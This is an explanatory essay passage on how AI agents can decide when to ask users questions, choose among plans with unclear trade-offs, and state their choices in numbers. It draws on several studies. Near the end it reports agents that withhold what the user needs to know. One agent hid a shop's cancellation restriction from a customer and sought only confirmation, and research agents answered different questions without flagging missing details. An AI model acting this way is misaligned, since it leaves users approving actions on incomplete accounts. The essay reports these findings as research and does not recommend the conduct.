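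An agent can't work out the priority of its question from its own task alone, because the priority also depends on which other agents are waiting. In another example, the user should answer agent A before agent B when only those two are waiting, but B before A once a third agent joins them. Wang and colleagues' method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other by sharing the user. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07 per cent of the best possible. On average, its cost was 18 per cent lower than that of always asking the most urgent question and 29 per cent lower than that of searching once and then asking.

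Wang and colleagues also had GPT-6.1 Sol carry out sets of four purchasing tasks without knowing the latest acceptable delivery date. When the user was rarely available and searching was expensive, their method saved 11 per cent on average compared with a version that ignored the other tasks, though the savings varied widely across the ten sets. When the user was always available and searching was expensive, the two methods cost exactly the same.

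In this model, an agent never proceeds on a guess, and the user's answers are always correct. Both assumptions fit facts such as a delivery date better than they fit preferences. The database agent can run D without an answer, and D will often be a good choice, so questions are less valuable to it than in the model.

### Training agents to ask

Instead of calculating the value of each question, developers can train an agent to judge when to ask. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, took precise requests about software and online research and had a language model make them vague. A simulated user kept the precise version and could answer questions from it. The agent's reward combined success on the task, respect for the user's preferences about being asked, and the effort of answering:

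- a bonus of 0.05 if the user could answer every question from the precise request
- a penalty of 0.1 for each question that made her think but that she couldn't answer
- a penalty of 0.5 for each question that required her to do extra work, such as reading the code

Before training, letting the agent ask questions didn't improve its results. Training raised its score from 38.6 to 56.3 out of 100 for finding the parts of a program that needed changing. The agent learned to ask at least one question for every vague software request, up from half, and for 85 per cent of vague research requests, up from 51 per cent. It still rarely asked when the request was precise. A version trained without the rewards and penalties for effort asked more and more questions that were hard or impossible for the user to answer.

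Sun and colleagues then asked 33 people with programming experience to work with the trained agent, the original model or GPT-5. The trained agent's average rating was 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the original and 3.79 for GPT-5. The trained agent asked questions in 98 per cent of sessions, and in 79 per cent people thought the number of questions was about right. Some complained that it asked generic questions or too many. It solved 71 per cent of problems and the original model solved 70 per cent, so people seem to have preferred it to the original mainly for how it communicated.

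The simulated users could answer every good question because the researchers had hidden the answer in the precise request. An agent trained this way may learn to look for missing facts, but a user who has never thought about how many extra minutes they would accept to avoid an error has no answer to give. The designers also chose the penalties, which set how much a user's time counts against the agent's reward. Training capped the total reward at 1, so the penalty for one demanding question could equal half the maximum reward, and some users would surely value their time differently.

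An answer also helps only if the agent can use it well. *COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 281 travel-planning tasks in which simulated users revealed their limits and said what they wanted to optimise, such as price. The leading models met all the limits in 70 to 90 per cent of tasks, but found one of the best available plans in only 20 to 60 per cent, mainly because they looked at too few options. The formula for the value of a question assumes that the agent will choose the best plan once it has the answer, so a question is worth less to an agent that often fails to do so.

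### Acting without an answer

If the user is away, or a question would cost too much, the agent has to choose a plan while it is still uncertain. If it trusts its probabilities, it can take the plan with the lowest expected cost, which was D in the first example. If it knows only that the weight on time is 0.6 or 0.3 and has no idea which is more likely, it can use minimax regret. The regret of a plan is how much worse it is than the best plan at the same weight:

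regret = cost of the plan − cost of the best plan at that weight

The agent finds the largest regret for each plan and picks the plan where it is smallest.

| Plan | Regret if the weight is 0.6 | Regret if the weight is 0.3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.170 | 0.507 | 0.507 |
| B | 0 | 0.116 | 0.116 |
| C | 0.051 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| D | 0.094 | 0 | 0.094 |
| E | 0.370 | 0.107 | 0.370 |

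The agent again runs D. A rule that compares the plans' worst costs, like the one used for hospital planning, would choose C, whose worst cost is 0.304 against 0.324 for D. But D's worst cost occurs at a weight of 0.6, where even the best plan costs 0.230, and regret includes only the 0.094 that a better choice could have avoided.

Minimax regret depends heavily on which weights the agent considers possible. If the higher weight were 0.65 instead of 0.6, C would have the smallest maximum regret. An agent that includes a very unlikely weight just to be safe can choose a different plan as a result.

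The agent can also follow *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* and rank one option above another only if it comes out ahead under every admissible weight, meaning every weight that fits what the user has said. B beats A and D beats E at every weight from 0.3 to 0.6, so the agent can drop A and E without asking. The order of B and D depends on the weight, so the agent defers on that question. If a language model judge has to give a verdict anyway, it can add an assumption, such as equal weights, but it should state that assumption.

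Language models don't always defer when they should. In one test, six models compared pairs of answers on five yes-or-no criteria, with instructions to name no winner if each answer was better on at least one criterion. They named a winner anyway in 9 to 81 per cent of such cases. Some models changed their choice when the two answers swapped places. Whenever a model kept its choice, it had picked the answer that did better on more criteria, even though the instructions ruled out majority voting. With reasoning switched on, the models tested broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements.

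When the instructions left the trade-off open, reasoning didn't solve the problem. GPT-6.1 Sol named a winner in 44 per cent of 400 conflicting cases, and in 30 per cent it did so without stating its assumption. The database agent is in a similar position, because its user hasn't given it a rule for choosing between B and D.

Assumptions about weights can lead to wrong verdicts even when they are stated openly. Using 30,425 human comparisons on four criteria, the study assumed that each criterion had a weight between 0.2 and 0.4. This settled 756 comparisons in which each answer was better on at least one criterion. About 3.9 per cent of these new verdicts contradicted the person's overall preference, compared with 0.9 per cent of the verdicts that needed no assumption. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong verdict would do.

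A judge can leave a comparison undecided, but the database agent eventually has to finish the job. If plan D begins with the same checks as plan B, the agent can put off choosing between them for 20 minutes. It asks the user to choose, starts work, and stops after B's checks if she picks B. If she hasn't replied by the time those checks finish, it continues with D.

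## How an agent can show which trade-off it has chosen

An agent that starts on plan D without an answer can still tell the user what it is doing. The easiest message, "I'll be fast but careful", doesn't confirm that they agree, because each may judge "fast" by a different standard. If the user has last month's five-minute script in mind and the agent has in mind the week her office normally spends, they will expect very different waits. The message also doesn't show which plan the agent chose, because it could send the same words before any of the five.

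A confirmation helps only if a misunderstanding would have changed it. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from simulated retail service. The researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code as the user. When the lookup returned that customer first, agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. When the lookup also checked a street the user knew, agents completed tasks at nearly the same rate as they did without the second customer.

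No one seems to have tested how people react when an agent repeats "fast but careful" to them. The best-measured parallel is the use of probability words such as "likely", where the writer's intended meaning is often recorded as a number.

### What readers make of "very likely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, officially defines its probability terms. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers estimated the intended probability and the lowest and highest values that would fit. One group saw only the sentences, and another could also open the table of definitions. A third group saw the official numerical range beside each term, and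 a fourth saw a narrower range.

| Term | Official meaning | Median estimate, no range in the sentence | Median estimate, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the sentences gave no ranges, 53 per cent of the estimates fell outside the official definitions, compared with 41 per cent when they did. Participants also differed widely, which the medians don't show. A quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70 per cent. Budescu and colleagues call it an illusion of communication when people assume that everyone understands such words as they do. The figures for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" may exaggerate the problem, because the researchers had reworded some sentences to include these terms, and three of those sentences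 ended up with double negatives.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a later study with almost 11,000 valid responses from 24 countries in 17 languages. People in every sample placed the terms closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC authors intended. Adding ranges beside the words raised agreement with the definitions from 27 to only 40 per cent. Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma that some people's own views about the climate may have influenced their answers.

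Where the numbers appear makes a big difference. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports, which have their own official definitions. They compared each person's range with the official one:

overlap = width the two ranges share ÷ width from the lowest end to the highest

If "very unlikely" officially means 5 to 20 per cent and a reader answers 1 to 15, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53 per cent. Readers' average overlap was 32 per cent with no definitions, 39 with a link to a table of them, 40 with a pop-up, and 66 with the range in brackets after the word. Only about half of the people given a link or pop-up used it. Many users will probably miss assumptions that an agent records in a log or on a settings page.

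The writer could instead adopt the readers' meanings. Budescu describes a reanalysis that set new boundaries for terms such as "likely" based on how Americans used them. Australian and British answers matched these boundaries about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the climate panel's own. But official bodies also define the terms differently from one another. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66 to 90 per cent to the European Food Safety Authority, 66 to 100 to the climate panel and 60 to 90 to NATO.

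"Fast" is probably easier to misunderstand than "likely", because probability has a familiar scale from 0 to 100 per cent and speed has no fixed scale. But a user should find it easier to accept "50 minutes" as stated than "greater than 90 per cent", since she has fewer opinions of her own about how long the agent's plan will take.

### Language models on the same words

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic asked 19 models what probability each of 11 expressions conveys. They put each question to each model ten times and compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and almost always gave the expected numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the other expressions, their numbers tended to be somewhat higher than people's.

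Estimates for "possible" varied most. The models' average was about 51 per cent and people's about 37, though the human average is misleading because some people put the word near zero and others near 50. When the researchers asked for an explanation as well as a number, most models' answers became more consistent but no closer to people's.

The study also tested whether models agree with themselves. A model received a number between 0 and 100 and chose a word for it. In a separate query, it received that word and gave a number. The error is the distance between the two numbers:

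error = |number given − number recovered|

A model that ignored the word and always answered 50 would be off by 25 points on average. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points. Claude Haiku 4.5, the model Tabach tested on "slightly" and "drastically", was off by 15. Four small models (GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen-14B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B) were off by 26 to 28 points, and Mistral-7B's results were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

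Developers could test an agent's messages in the same way. One session describes the chosen plan to the user, and a fresh session estimates the minutes and errors from that description. If the message were "fast but careful" for all five plans, the test would have to fail for at least four of them, because the second session can't recover different numbers from identical messages. Passing would show only that the model interprets its own wording consistently, and the user might still interpret it differently.

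A model may also interpret a word much as people do but use it differently in its own answers. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) assigned each of GPT-4o's expressions of confidence a probability, based on how often the answers containing it were correct. On a set of science questions, "very likely" got a value of 0.355, while people put it at 0.853. Some of these values look unreliable, since "likely" came out at exactly zero, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Still, a user who reads "this will very likely take under an hour" would be safer with a number beside the words.

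### Four messages about plan D

The agent can reveal its choice in several ways:

| Form | Message | What it reveals | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical restatement | "This should take about 50 minutes and leave about 8 errors." | the expected result | a few seconds |
| Rejected alternative | "I could finish in 20 minutes, but that would leave about 40 errors. I assumed you'd wait at least a minute to avoid an error." | that there was a choice, and the exchange rate behind it | comparing two plans |
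| Comparison class | "I'm counting 50 minutes as fast because your office usually needs a week." | what "fast" meant to the agent | checking whether the comparison is the right one |
| Report afterwards | "The job took 53 minutes. I did the extra checks for duplicates, which added about half an hour. The old version is saved." | what the agent actually did | reading it later, and perhaps undoing the work |

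The numerical restatement is the easiest way to guard against a large misunderstanding. A user who expected to wait five minutes will notice that the figure is 50. But she won't learn from it that she could have had the database in 20 minutes with 40 errors, so she can't judge whether the extra half hour is worthwhile.

An agent can show which trade-off it has chosen by describing an alternative it rejected. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) presents a method for generating these explanations automatically. For each objective, a planner looks for an alternative on the Pareto frontier that does better on that objective by some minimum amount. The agent then uses a template to explain what the user would gain and lose by switching, and that it didn't consider the gain worth the loss.

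The minimum time that an alternative to plan D must save affects which plan the user hears about. If the minimum is 10 minutes, the agent mentions plan C, which saves 20 minutes and adds 26 errors. If it is 25 minutes, the agent mentions plan B. Plan C is more useful to someone with a meeting in half an hour, but the agent shows more about its exchange rate by mentioning B, because choosing D over B implies that an error is worth at least 56 seconds, compared with 46 seconds for choosing D over C.

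Sukkerd and colleagues tested the messages on 99 people, who judged a delivery robot's routes through a building. Each participant received a list of costs, such as one dollar per second of travel, and had to decide whether the proposed route was the best available at those costs. Everyone saw the route with its travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness. Half the participants also saw between one and three rejected alternatives, which made the odds of a correct judgement 3.8 times as high. The fitted model implies these rates for a typical participant and question:

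| What the participant saw | Correct when the route was the best one | Correct when a better one existed |
|---|---|---|
| Route and its figures | 68% | 44% |
| The same, with rejected alternatives | 89% | 75% |

The figures for a chosen plan are a poor basis for approving it unless the user can compare them with an alternative. For the database, the agent would only need to add one clause: "About 50 minutes and 8 errors; a 20-minute version would leave about 40." It can also state its exchange rate between time and errors if it expects to reuse it.

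Naming the comparison class can reveal a different kind of mistake, such as an outdated standard for "fast". If the agent says its plan is fast compared with doing the job by hand, and the user replies that the office stopped doing that years ago, the agent can correct its standard for future jobs too. It could also store the standard as a readable rule, as Sethuraman and colleagues' navigation robot does with preferences. The comparison is not very informative without the numbers, however, since almost any plan is fast compared with something.

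After finishing, the agent can report the actual time taken, but it may still have to estimate the number of remaining errors. Suppose it rechecks 500 random records and finds no errors. It can then be 95 per cent confident that the whole database contains fewer than about 60 errors. That isn't precise enough to distinguish plan D's result from plan B's, so the agent should report the size of the check as well as its result.

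The report may also come too late. Zhao and colleagues propose that an agent should act only if, for each claim the action depends on, the agent has confirmed it, the user has answered the question, or the agent discloses the assumption while the action can still be undone. Their cases concern facts, such as whether a folder is empty, but the rule suits trade-offs too. If the agent keeps the old database, the user can still reject a merge, but she can't get back the 50 minutes. The agent should therefore announce the expected time at the start.

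Agents don't reliably disclose how they interpreted a vague request unless asked. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested three agents that search the web and write reports. When a request left out important details, the agents could return a well-cited answer to a different question from the one the user meant, usually without indicating that anything was missing.

### Whether numbers suggest too much precision

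A figure such as "about 8 errors" may sound more certain than the forecast behind it. Budescu notes that most people avoid exact probabilities for this reason, and Wintle and colleagues describe similar resistance in organisations that worry about an "illusion of rigor". They also describe a Canadian intelligence unit that, between 2004 and 2011, put numbers such as 1/10 beside its probability words. Some staff feared that readers would think the numbers came from scientific measurement. According to Barnes, people got used to the scheme and paid more attention to the judgements. That is encouraging, but it is one person's account, and he promoted the scheme in his own unit.

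The climate experiment, which provides better evidence, found that participants who saw the narrower range for "very likely" gave intervals 11 percentage points wide, compared with 23 for those who saw the official range. Readers evidently notice how precise a range is. An agent can therefore express its doubts by writing "40 to 60 minutes, 3 to 15 errors", if its forecasts support that. The same result shows that a range that is too narrow is dangerous, because readers will probably believe it. Budescu and colleagues recommend making the message as precise as the evidence.

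The agent should state the exchange rate between time and errors only as precisely as the choice requires. Plan D is right for anyone who would wait between about one and nearly seven minutes to avoid an error. If the agent reported a rate of 1 minute 22 seconds, the user might waste time disputing the 22 seconds.

Words also convey things that numbers don't. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues ran eight experiments with 4,150 participants and found that negative terms such as "unlikely" suggested less agreement among scientists than positive ones such as "a small probability". An agent's choice between "only 8 errors" and "8 errors remaining" might similarly affect how its user feels about the same result, so the agent should keep the wording around its numbers neutral.

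### Whether people approve whatever they see

A user who replies "OK" may have considered the trade-off or just wanted to dismiss the message. Sukkerd and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt such approvals. Participants who saw only the figures for the proposed route would typically miss a better one more than half the time, and they were about as confident when the route was wrong for them as when it was right.

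But people tend to accept a trade-off only when it improves something the user cares about. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, asked 20 people to choose travel plans for described travellers. One plan met the traveller's request, and the other broke one of its conditions but was better in another way, such as offering much cheaper meals at a lower-rated restaurant. In every scenario where the traveller cared about the improvement, most participants chose the plan that broke the condition. When the traveller didn't care about it, most chose the plan that met the request.

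Zhang and colleagues also found that showing users plans can reveal trade-offs they hadn't thought to mention. In simulations, an agent could get up to ten responses from a user before it revised her request, and a separate planner then looked for a plan she would accept. The planner succeeded in 35 per cent of cases when the agent had shown her plans outside the request one at a time, and in 22 per cent when it had only asked about her preferences. When agents chose their own actions, they showed plans only about a tenth of the time. If the database user had set a limit of half an hour, the agent could show her C and D together and let her decide whether 26 fewer errors were worth another 20 minutes.

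Both studies with people tested approval under more favorable conditions than everyday use. Participants knew their task was to judge the plans, and they worked from preferences the researchers had given them. A user who gets her fifth confirmation message of the morning may not read it. Asking "20 minutes with 40 errors, or 50 minutes with 8?" might help, because she can't just reply "OK", but she could still pick one without thinking.

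A user's approval means even less if the agent leaves out something she needs to know. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) describes two agents helping a customer who wanted to return some items and cancel others. The shop could cancel only the whole pending order. One agent explained this, and the customer decided not to cancel. The other agent, which had to write private notes before acting, didn't tell the customer about the restriction. It asked the customer only to confirm the reason for cancelling, and the customer did.
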